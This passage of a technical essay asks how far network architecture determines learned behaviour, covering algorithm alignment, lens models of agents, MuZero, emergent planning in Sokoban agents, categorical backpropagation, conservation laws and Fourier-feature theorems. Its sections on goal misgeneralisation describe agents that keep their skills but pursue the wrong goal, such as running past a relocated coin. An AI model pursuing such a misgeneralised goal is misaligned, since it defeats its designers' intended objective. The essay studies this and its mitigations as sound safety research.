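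Even if the maps are limited to a reasonable class, a network may match more than one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues credit Méloux and colleagues (2025) with showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. To choose between the explanations, researchers need interventions whose predicted results differ, as they did with the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication.

Geiger and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a network almost always follows the same-or-different algorithm but treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, while the original algorithm matches it only approximately. But we can say that the network misrepresents that pair only under the original algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that this simpler algorithm may explain and predict more. If the network is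 part of a larger system that corrects its wrong answer, that is another reason to prefer the original. Choosing between the two algorithms then requires knowing how the network is used, as well as its architecture and weights.

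## Can the design of an agent reveal what it has learned to pursue?

An agent's outputs affect the inputs it receives next. A program that plays a video game is an agent, because each move changes what appears on the screen. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts, the environment returns rewards, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The designer chooses the rewards, but they shape the agent's behaviour only in the situations that training covers. The agent's behaviour in other situations reveals the goal it has learned.

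### The agent as a lens

Category theorists describe an agent as a *lens*, a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. In the definition given by *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021), the forward function X → Y can turn an observation into an action. The backward function X × R → S takes the observation and the resulting payoff, and passes feedback to whatever came before. A *parametrised* lens adds a set of weights P to the forward function and a set of feedback signals Q for those weights to the backward one:

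- forward: P × X → Y
- backward: P × X × R → S × Q

Composing two such lenses collects their weights side by side, as in Para.

The lens specifies what kind of payoff the agent receives, but not what the agent aims for. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds the aim separately, as a *selection relation*. This relation lists the choices an agent accepts, given what each available choice would lead to. For example, an agent that maximises its payoff accepts only the choices with the highest payoff.

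They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If each player maximises their own payoff, the only stable outcome is that both defect. If a single player makes both decisions and maximises the total, both cooperate, because that gives a total of 6, rather than 5 or 2. The rules and payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the selection relation differs.

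This framework can represent aims because a theorist specifies them. When engineers train a network, they instead specify a reward and an update rule, and the network's aim depends on the final weights θ*. Capucci and colleagues remark that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself.

Two simple agents can have the same lens but behave differently. Each stands in a corridor and sees x = 1 if a coin is on its right and x = −1 if the coin is on its left. Each moves right with a probability that rises with ax + b and is one half when ax + b = 0. The agent with a = 5 and b = 0 nearly always goes to the coin, while the agent with a = 0 and b = 5 nearly always goes right, wherever the coin is.

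If the coin is always on the agent's right during training, x is always 1 and only the sum a + b affects the reward. Gradient training then changes a and b by equal amounts, so a − b stays the same. But a − b determines what the agent does when the coin is on its left, so this behaviour depends entirely on the starting weights. Training with the coin on the left fixes this, because it raises a and lowers b.

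### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in full-sized networks. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. They trained convolutional networks for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

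When the coin was moved to a random place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This is called *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. In a *capability* failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. The architecture and the reward were the same throughout, so an engineer could not have predicted from either which agents would go for the coin.

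*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Agents needed more varied training in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

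"Run right", "go to the end wall" and "go where the coin used to be" all earn full reward when the coin is always at the end. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "run right". (The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, describes the agent as going to the coin's original location.)

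The network has a second output, the *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. Its estimate peaked just before the permeable wall, but the agent kept running. The two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they came from one network trained on one reward.

### What decides between goals that earn the same reward?

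Theory explains why such failures are possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal behaviour in every training situation but differ sharply elsewhere. If training can produce any capable agent that behaves optimally in those situations, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) extends this to training that includes a few levels where the goals conflict. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in 2% of levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may produce this agent. That outcome isn't guaranteed, and in CoinRun, including conflicts in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference.

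They also prove that a different training objective avoids the problem. An agent's *regret* in a level is the gap between its score and the best possible score. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps placing the cheese away from the corner. An ideal policy that can see the whole level has no regret in any level, so a policy within ε of the ideal has a regret of at most ε in every level. It therefore does well at the intended goal on any mixture of those levels.

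In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct in the levels the adversary finds. Both theorems are about the objective and the levels, and they apply to all possible policies, regardless of which network computes them.

The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 convolutional agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned two goals in succession. Brown and Young then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

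The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

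Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, in line with earlier findings on convolutional networks. But Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more in one of their mazes. They trained a convolutional agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The networks and images differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't well controlled, but knowing that an agent is convolutional isn't enough to predict which feature it will follow.

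Brown and Young can predict an agent's preferences much better from its training history. Their method simulates how a few numbers representing what the agent values would change as training rewards each goal in turn. It also works for kinds of training sequence that they did not use to fit it. The architecture still matters, because the method's settings reflect which features the networks treat as similar, but Brown and Young fit those settings to the behaviour of trained agents.

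### A model that evaluates only familiar plans

Some designs include a part with a specific job, such as predicting the consequences of actions. MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, has a component called a model, which turns the current situation into a list of numbers, then predicts the next list and the reward for each action. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. Training teaches the model to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices, but doesn't require it to predict what the agent will see.

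In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested this component in three environments: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. From each sampled situation, they ran every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) in both the learned model and the real environment, and compared the total rewards. The model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the first two environments, models from early in training also gave inaccurate estimates of how well the same agent's later, better policies would perform.

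MuZero nevertheless plays well, partly because its search avoids the model's weak spots. A separate output, the *policy prior*, gives each action a probability π based on past play. The search repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c · π · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the action's estimated value, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the prior gives action A 95% and action B 5%, and the search has tried A 16 times and B never. The second term is then 0.28 for A and 0.25 for B, so if their estimated values are equal, the search picks A yet again. With equal priors, the terms would be 0.15 and 2.5, and the search would have turned to B long before.

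He and colleagues therefore replaced the prior with equal probabilities and MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model alone. This search failed completely in the lander and Breakout tasks, and in the pole task it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. When they restored the prior, searching with the learned model did better than acting on the prior alone in the pole and lander tasks, but not in Breakout.

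The component predicts rewards accurately over a few steps of familiar play, but it isn't a general model of the environment that could be used to evaluate any plan. He and colleagues speculate that it mainly gives MuZero a richer way to represent its values and policy, and they caution that their results may not hold for systems with other training losses. The component's label, like those of the fast and slow modules in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, describes what the designers intended.

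### Planning without a planner

Agents can also learn to plan without a component designed for it. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional recurrent network called DRC on Sokoban. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. The table compares DRC with other designs after a billion steps of training.

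| Network | Planning structure in the design | Test levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulated futures | 84% |
| LSTM without convolutions | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Dynamic programming | 56% |

Planning structure can help when it suits the task. In a simple navigation task, VIN solved 80% of mazes after a million steps while DRC solved 30%, though DRC was slightly ahead after ten million. In Sokoban, DRC solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when researchers gave it extra time before its first move, which suggests but doesn't prove that it was planning.

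Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a trained DRC. Each layer of the network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board. A linear classifier used these numbers to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. The predictions for all the squares together formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had more time. Classifiers given only the board did far worse. This control matters because a complex enough classifier could have done the planning itself.

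Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the classifier's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

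In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements on harder levels up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that the network compared the values of competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) revised this account by examining the weights more closely. It found that individual channels of the network store the plan directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The learned convolutions extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, and when two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the stored contents of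 the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The main findings held in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

The plans also show a small difference between the agent's goal and its reward. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so an accurate estimate of a path's value would be lower for longer paths, but the values in the path channels don't depend on length. The agent usually prefers short paths anyway, because its plans grow a few squares at a time and a short path connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless here, but they found it by studying the trained weights, and nothing in the design indicates it.

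### Telling the agent its goal

A designer could give the network an extra input g that states the goal, so that it computes f(θ, x, g). But the network still has to learn to use this input. The corridor agent already has such an input, since x tells it where the coin is, and with a = 0 it ignores x. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues wrote a grid-world policy by hand that receives the goal's coordinates but always walks to where the goal used to be. This example shows only that a network with a goal input could behave this way, not that training would produce it.

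If the stated goal varies during training and the agent needs it to earn reward, ignoring it reduces the agent's reward. This again depends on the data, and the agent may still misinterpret the input. Suppose an instruction says "go to the yellow line" and every yellow object in training is a line. An agent that takes this to mean "go to anything yellow" earns full reward.

A designer can go further and keep the goal out of the trained weights. For example, a chess program can search using the true rules and a fixed definition of winning. If it had unlimited time to search, its design would determine what it pursues. Real programs can examine only some of the possible moves. In systems like AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, learned networks guide which moves the search examines and estimate the value of the positions where it stops. The program's behaviour depends more on training when its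 search relies more on these networks.

### Limits that hold for every weight setting

An agent's design determines what it can observe, remember and output, whatever its weights. If a camera makes red and blue objects look identical, the agent can't learn to prefer red ones by sight. The CoinRun networks had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so a trained network's action probabilities depended only on the current frame. These agents could not pursue a goal that depended on something they saw earlier unless the current frame still showed a trace of it. Guez and colleagues point out that a ResNet can't carry a half-finished plan from one move to the next, while DRC can.

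The limits of the whole agent may not apply to what its parts have learned. DRC's final layers accept only boards of 10 × 10 squares. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with their linear classifiers, and the same recurrent layers solved a 13 × 17 level.

Design can also make a learned policy easier to inspect. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of tests that a person can read. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The trained tree showed that the agent had learned a solution only for this layout, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. They present this as goal misgeneralisation, although by Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is a capability failure.

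## Does an algebraic description of training close the gap?

The final weights θ* come from training, which an algebra of architectures leaves out. Category theorists have described training too, and their theorems show exactly how a training step for a whole network breaks down into steps for its parts. It is less clear how much those theorems imply about the final weights.

### Learners that pass requests backwards

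Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by one weight, first a and then b, so that it computes f(x) = abx. Its only training example is the input 1 with the target output 2. This example gives a target for the second layer's output but none for the first's, so an update rule for each layer is not enough to train them together.

Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, supply the missing piece. They define a *learner* from A to B as four things:

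- a set P of possible weights
- an implementation P × A → B, which computes the output
- an update rule P × A × B → P, which takes the current weights, an input and its right answer, and returns new weights
- a request P × A × B → A, which takes the same three things and returns a corrected input

Each learner passes its request back to the learner before it, which treats the request as the right answer for its own output.

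For example, let a = 1 and b = 0.5, with squared error and a step size of 0.1. The first layer outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.5, which is 1.5 too low. The second layer raises b to 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.65 and computes a request of 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 for the first layer. The first layer's output of 1 is 0.75 below this request, so it raises a to 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 1.075. Differentiating the error of the whole network gives the same new weights.

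The main theorem generalises this agreement. For a fixed step size and a suitable error function, gradient descent gives a functor from parametrised functions (the arrows of Para) to learners. This means that joining two networks and then working out the gradient step gives the same result as working out a learner for each network and then joining the learners, which is how backpropagation works. The theorem holds however the network is divided into parts, not only layer by layer. It also covers weight tying, where a shared weight changes by the sum of the changes from its separate uses.

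An error function is suitable if the prediction x and the error's derivative with respect to x together determine the right answer y. The derivative of ½(x − y)² is x − y, and subtracting that from x gives y. The derivative of |x − y| can only be 1 or −1, which shows whether y is below or above x but not how far away it is, so a learner could not turn it into a definite request.

### Training as a lens

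The previous section described agents as lenses that carry payoffs backwards. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) uses lenses that carry derivatives backwards. The forward part computes a layer's output, and the backward part turns a desired change in the output into desired changes in the input and the weights. The chain rule guarantees that these lenses compose correctly.

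They then treat the other parts of training as lenses too. The loss is a parametrised map with the right answer in place of the weights. The learning rate is a lens that turns the loss into the first backward signal. The optimiser is a reparameterisation that combines the current weights with the desired change to give new weights. It can also store state, as *momentum* does by carrying part of the previous change into the next one. Because the loss is a separate component, the error function no longer has to meet Fong and colleagues' condition.

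The framework covers widely used optimisers such as Adam, and also circuits whose weights are single bits. Attaching the optimiser to the input instead of the weights gives *deep dreaming*, which can alter a picture of a landscape so that a classifier gives it a higher score for "cat". Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a small software library based on the framework, and a handwritten-digit classifier built with it was about as accurate as the same model in a standard library. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) gives a later account of the framework.

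This work also corrected an error in the original theorem. Fong and colleagues counted two networks as the same arrow if an invertible change of weights turns one into the other. Gavranović's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), gives a short counterexample, which it credits to Cruttwell. The networks p + x and 3p + x express the same functions and count as the same arrow, because tripling the weight turns one into the other. If both start at p = 0 and take one training step on the input 0 with the right answer 1, using a step size of 0.1, the first network moves to p = 0.1 and outputs 0.1. In the second, the derivative is three times as large, so p moves to 0.3 and the output is 0.9. A functor must send equal arrows to equal learners, but these two learners are different.

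The repair is to make a reparameterisation a lens too, so that it converts weights in one direction and changes to the weights in the other. Cruttwell and colleagues call the error small, and the calculation for any particular choice of weights was already correct. But the counterexample shows that the set of functions an architecture can express doesn't determine even a single step of training, because the step also depends on how the engineer parameterised those functions.

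### One step and a whole run

Both accounts prove that the parts of a single update compose. Cruttwell and colleagues also sketch how successive updates compose, by treating each update as an arrow from P to P whose parameter is a training example instead of the weights. A thousand of these arrows compose into a function that takes a thousand examples and some starting weights and returns the final weights. They describe the result as a trajectory "parameterised by the dataset", and note that different data lead to different paths.

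The algebraic description of a training run is correct, but finding the outcome still requires running the training or analysing its dynamics. For example, Gavranović derives the exact update for a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other, and remarks that researchers are still studying the complex dynamics of such systems.

The definition of a learner doesn't require any progress. For example, a learner whose update rule always returns the old weights satisfies the definition. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't require learners to converge, and suggest that the theory of well-behaved lenses might help to supply such a requirement.

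Gradient descent can fail to converge even when every step composes correctly. If the two-weight network starts at (a, b) = (0.1, 0.1) and is trained with step size 0.6, its multiplier ab ends up alternating between about 1.07 and 2.60 instead of settling at 2. No solution is stable at this step size. The functor theorem holds for every positive step size, so it applies equally to this run and to one that converges.

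### The same function with different weights

Now let the steps become so small that the weights move continuously, a limit called *gradient flow*. With the loss (ab − 2)²/2, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −(ab − 2)b and db/dt = −(ab − 2)a.

Weights that start at (1, 0) end near (1.60, 1.25), and weights that start at (0.1, 0.1) end near (1.41, 1.41). Both networks compute 2x, but they split the factor of 2 differently between the layers.

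Neither layer had a target of its own. The second layer's requests don't give the first layer a fixed target, because they change with the second layer's weights. Once the whole network gives the right answer, the second layer's request equals the value it received, so any output of the first layer counts as correct. The first layer therefore has no separate task to train on, and we can't obtain the trained network by training each layer separately and joining the results.

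Algebra can nevertheless explain these two end points. Multiplying a by any positive number c and dividing b by c leaves abx unchanged. The loss therefore stays level along this direction in the space of weights, which is (a, −b), and its gradient must be perpendicular to it:

a · ∂L/∂a − b · ∂L/∂b = 0.

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, so a · da/dt − b · db/dt = 0. The left-hand side is half the rate of change of a² − b², so a² − b² stays constant throughout training.

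The constant is 1 for the run from (1, 0). The final weights must satisfy a² − b² = 1 and ab = 2, which gives a² = (1 + √17)/2, or a ≈ 1.60. The constant is 0 for the run from (0.1, 0.1), so a and b end up equal. The architecture provides the conservation law, the starting weights fix the constant, and the data determine that ab must equal 2. If ab had to equal 3, the run from (1, 0) would end near (1.88, 1.59).

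Two starting points with the same constant and the same data can still lead to different functions. The constant is also 0 at (−0.1, −0.1), which leads to (−1.41, −1.41), and at (0.1, −0.1), from which the weights shrink to (0, 0) and the network outputs zero for every input. That last run depends on a perfect balance that any disturbance would upset.

### Conservation laws in larger networks

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, prove a general version. If a smooth transformation of the weights leaves the loss unchanged and meets a further technical condition, some quantity stays constant under gradient flow. They compare the result to Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities such as energy. The table shows the three kinds of symmetry they study. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and batch normalisation rescales each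 neuron's input according to its spread over a group of examples.

| Weights | Change that leaves the loss the same | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| From one unit into a softmax | Add the same number to each | Their sum |
| Into a neuron with batch normalisation | Multiply all by the same positive number | The sum of their squares |
| Into and out of a ReLU neuron | Multiply those going in by c and divide those going out by c | The difference between the two sums of squares |

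These symmetries come from the architecture, so the laws hold for any data set. Unlike the equivariance theorems, the laws concern the path of training.

The learning process need not share the loss's symmetry, though. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute x, but under gradient flow the multiplier ab grows at a rate of 2 from the first and about 100 from the second. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) makes this point about normalisation layers, where rescaling the weights leaves the loss the same but changes how fast the network learns. According to the paper, this gives such networks a form of automatic step-size control, similar to that of the optimiser RMSProp.

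### How ordinary training breaks the laws

Engineers train networks in steps of finite size rather than with gradient flow, and they often add momentum or *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

In the two-weight network, a gradient step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 2)². With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), a² − b² falls from 1 to about 0.86, and training ends near (1.57, 1.27). Weight decay has a larger effect. At strength λ under gradient flow, a² − b² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.1, the runs from (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1) both end near (1.38, 1.38), where the network computes 1.9x and so no longer fits the data exactly.

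Momentum breaks the law for a different reason. Each gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction at the weights where the optimiser computed it. In the two-weight network, that direction turns as the weights move, so a gradient carried over from an earlier step is no longer perpendicular to it.

Kunin and colleagues derived equations for how the formerly constant quantities should change and tested them on VGG-16, an image network with more than ten million weights. The predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly. For weights feeding a softmax, the use of finite steps does not affect the sum, which decays at a rate set by the weight decay. The sum still decayed smoothly with a momentum setting of 0.9 but oscillated at 0.99, as the theory predicts.

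With batch normalisation, each gradient step is at right angles to the neuron's weight vector and so lengthens it, while weight decay shortens it. When the two effects balance, the vector's length stays constant and it turns at speed √(2λ/η), where λ is the strength of the weight decay and η is the step size. In this simple form of the theory, which ignores the randomness of the training batches, the data determine which way the vector turns but not how fast.

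Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré continued this line of research with studies of conservation laws for gradient flows in 2023 and for momentum and non-Euclidean flows in 2024. Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) cite both studies in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, which examines training at step sizes close to the limit set by the curvature of the loss.

### How much the laws constrain

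For VGG-16 with batch normalisation, Kunin and colleagues count 12,751 combinations of weights whose behaviour they can describe exactly, but the weights can also move in millions of other directions. Only the equation for the softmax sums can predict a whole run from its start. The other two include the accumulated sizes of the gradients, which depend on the data and have to be measured during training.

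The softmax sum also has no effect on what the network computes, since adding the same number to all those weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. The other conserved quantities are similarly limited. In the two-weight network, every multiplier ab is compatible with every value of a² − b², so the conservation law alone doesn't exclude any function. It restricts which weights can implement a function from a given start and affects how quickly training reaches that function. Proving which features gradient flow reaches also requires assumptions about the data and the starting weights.

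A symmetry that comes from the data can matter much more. The fixed difference between the corridor agent's two weights, described in the previous section, is a conserved quantity of the same kind, but it determined what the agent did when the coin was on its left. Adding levels with the coin on the left removes both the symmetry and the conservation law without changing the architecture.

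## Which theorems predict learned structure, and which are missing?

Mathematicians have proved a few theorems about which features networks learn. They apply to small networks, mostly trained on group tasks for which experiments had already found the features.

### The widest margin

A network that learns to add modulo p usually builds its answer from a few frequencies, although other weights would also get every sum right. Morwani and colleagues explain this by the *margin*, which is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. Doubling every weight widens the gaps without changing any answer, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

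The network has one hidden layer and no biases. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, u, v and w. Given a and b, the neuron adds (u(a) + v(b))² × w(c) to the score of each possible answer c. The theorem applies when the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the data are the complete table of sums. In every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron's three lists are cosine waves of the same frequency, and the phase of w is the sum of the phases of u and v. Every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

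The proof starts with the average gap over all sums and all wrong answers. A neuron's contribution to this average is proportional to a sum over the nonzero frequencies, where each term is the product of the Fourier coefficients of u, v and w. If a neuron of fixed size is spread evenly over k frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √k, so each product of three shrinks by k√k. There are k products, so the total is 1/√k of what a single frequency would give. This makes the contribution 29% smaller with two frequencies and 50% smaller with four.

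The margin depends on the smallest gap, though, not the average. Morwani and colleagues therefore combine single-frequency neurons into a network whose gaps are all equal, so its smallest gap equals its average gap. No network of the same size has a larger average gap, so none has a larger margin.

An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019) connects this to training. If the loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the weights that minimize the loss approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Gradient descent may not find that minimum, although it came close in the experiments. The penalty is also unusual because it depends on the cube of each neuron's size. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, a typical neuron had only about 90% of its power at one frequency.

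The prediction that every frequency occurs agrees with what McCracken and colleagues found in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. It doesn't hold for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used five of 56 frequencies.

Morwani and colleagues apply the same method to parity. The network receives n bits, but the label depends only on whether an even or odd number of k particular bits are negative. In the widest-margin solution, every active neuron puts weights of equal size on those k bits and zero weight on the others. The architecture treats all n bits alike, so only the data can determine which weights are zero.

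For group composition, they prove that each neuron uses one irreducible representation and that every irreducible representation except the trivial one appears in the network. The result requires that the group's representations can be written with real numbers and that a certain inequality holds, as it does for permutations of up to five objects. Without the inequality, each neuron still uses one representation, but some may be missing.

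### Invariance can force the weights into waves

In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) derive Fourier features by assuming that a network has become invariant under a finite group and working out what its weights must be. Their derivation does not use a loss.

A neuron with complex weights W reads a signal x on a ring of d positions and outputs |Wx|², the squared size of the weighted sum. Shifting the signal has the same effect on this sum as shifting the weights the other way. If shifts never change the output, the shifted weights must therefore give the same output as the original ones for every signal. This is possible only if the shifted weights equal the original ones multiplied by a complex number z of size 1. Each weight is then z times its neighbour, and going once round the ring returns to the first weight, so zᵈ = 1. The weights form a wave with a whole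 number of cycles, such as 1, i, −1, −i on four positions.

For other groups, the same argument leads to an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear transformation. If the weights were real instead of complex, z could only be 1 or −1, so a single neuron could have only constant or alternating weights. Marchetti and colleagues leave a version for real weights to future work.

The theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks that add up their outputs over all positions. These networks are shift-invariant even with random filters, which aren't waves, because a shift only moves activity between neurons that the next step treats identically. For deep networks, the theorem requires the later layers to weight the first-layer neurons differently, at least for small activations. Invariance produces Fourier weights only when the network can't achieve it by moving activity between interchangeable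 neurons.

Under stronger assumptions, one can also recover the group from the weights. To find the product gh, one multiplies W(g) and W(h) component by component and looks for the element whose weights are closest to the result. Marchetti and colleagues prove that this still works when the invariance is only approximate, within stated bounds. They trained networks to give the same output for transformed copies of a signal, and recovered the correct multiplication tables of three groups with six or eight elements. The theorem doesn't show that training will achieve invariance.

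### How each neuron comes to choose one representation

The theorem on group composition by He and colleagues describes how the weights change during training from a random start. Each neuron in their network has the same three lists of weights, u, v and w, now with one weight for each group element, and a scale that multiplies the neuron's output. The network trains on the full composition table in two stages. In the first, the scale is small and fixed, each list keeps norm 1, and gradient flow changes only the lists' directions. In the second, only the scale changes.

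While the scores are small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. Lowering the loss then means raising the right answer's score above the average score. Each score is a sum of contributions from individual neurons, so each neuron trains almost independently of the others.

Expanding (u(a) + v(b))² gives u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first term depends only on a. For a fixed a, the right answer ab runs through the whole group as b varies, so this term favours no answer overall. The same is true of v(b)². Only the mixed term matters, and each neuron therefore climbs the energy

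E = average over all pairs (a, b) of u(a) · v(b) · (w(ab) − w̄),

where w̄ is the average of w. The architecture determines that u, v and w are multiplied together, while the task determines the product ab. The same network trained on another group's table would climb a different energy.

The energy can be written as a sum with one term for each irreducible representation. For a commutative group, each term is the same product of three Fourier coefficients that appears in Morwani and colleagues' proof. Because the lists have fixed length, one representation can grow only if others shrink.

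A case with two frequencies shows how this competition ends. Suppose all three lists have coefficient α at the first frequency and β at the second, with α² + β² = 1. In suitable units, E = α³ + β³, and the coefficients change at the rates

dα/dt = α² − Eα and dβ/dt = β² − Eβ.

If α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, then E = 0.728, so α rises at a rate of 0.058 and β falls at a rate of 0.077. The ratio α/β grows at a relative rate of α − β, so its growth speeds up as the gap widens, until α is close to 1 and β is close to 0.

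If α and β are exactly equal, at about 0.71, both rates are zero and the flow stops. This point is a *saddle*, where the slightest imbalance grows and raises the energy. To prove that a neuron ends up with one representation, He and colleagues have to show that training doesn't stop at points like this one. They classify all the equilibria for a general finite group and rule out the unwanted ones in two ways.

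The first argument covers equilibria with negative energy. For each representation, the difference between the squared sizes of the coefficients in two of the lists shrinks while the energy is positive and grows while it is negative. If a neuron approached an equilibrium with negative energy, any initial difference would grow without limit, which is impossible for lists of fixed length. A neuron can therefore approach such an equilibrium only if it starts with no difference. He and colleagues prove a similar condition for zero-energy equilibria in which only the trivial representation is active.

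The remaining unwanted equilibria are *strict saddles*, where the energy curves upward in at least one direction. The starting points that flow into a strict saddle form a set with fewer dimensions than the space of weights, so a random start has probability zero of landing in that set. The neuron therefore "almost surely" reaches an equilibrium with positive energy, where a single representation and its complex conjugate remain.

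When a group isn't commutative, some of its representations consist of d × d matrices, and the corresponding coefficients are d × d matrices too. The theorem shows that the surviving coefficients have *rank one*, meaning that each is a single column multiplied by a single row. Each list therefore uses just one number from a representation's matrix, found by applying the matrix to one fixed vector and measuring the result along another. The coefficient for w is also proportional to the product of those for v and u, and similar relations hold for the other two. For commutative groups, this reduces to the rule that the phase of w is the sum of the other two phases.

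In the experiments, neurons tended to learn large representations, even though small ones can reach higher energy values. Large representations have more entries, so a random start gives them a bigger share of each list's length, and the competition then amplifies this lead. He and colleagues observed this bias but didn't prove it.

Their results for commutative groups go further, but they assume that both inputs share one list of weights and that the group has an odd number of elements, so that no nontrivial representation is its own conjugate. With infinitely many neurons, the frequencies and phases then spread out evenly, and the right answer always gets the highest score. Apart from a constant and a common factor, the right answer ab scores 2, while aa and bb score 1 each. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets a score of 2, and the wrong answers 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 +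 4) each get a score of 1.

They also prove that the pattern emerges exponentially fast for these groups, but only by treating its two parts separately. They show that the phases align if a single frequency is present, and that the frequency with the largest starting coefficient comes to dominate if the phases are already aligned. For non-commutative groups, perfect accuracy has so far been found only in experiments, and the proof that the second stage drives the loss to zero assumes perfect accuracy.

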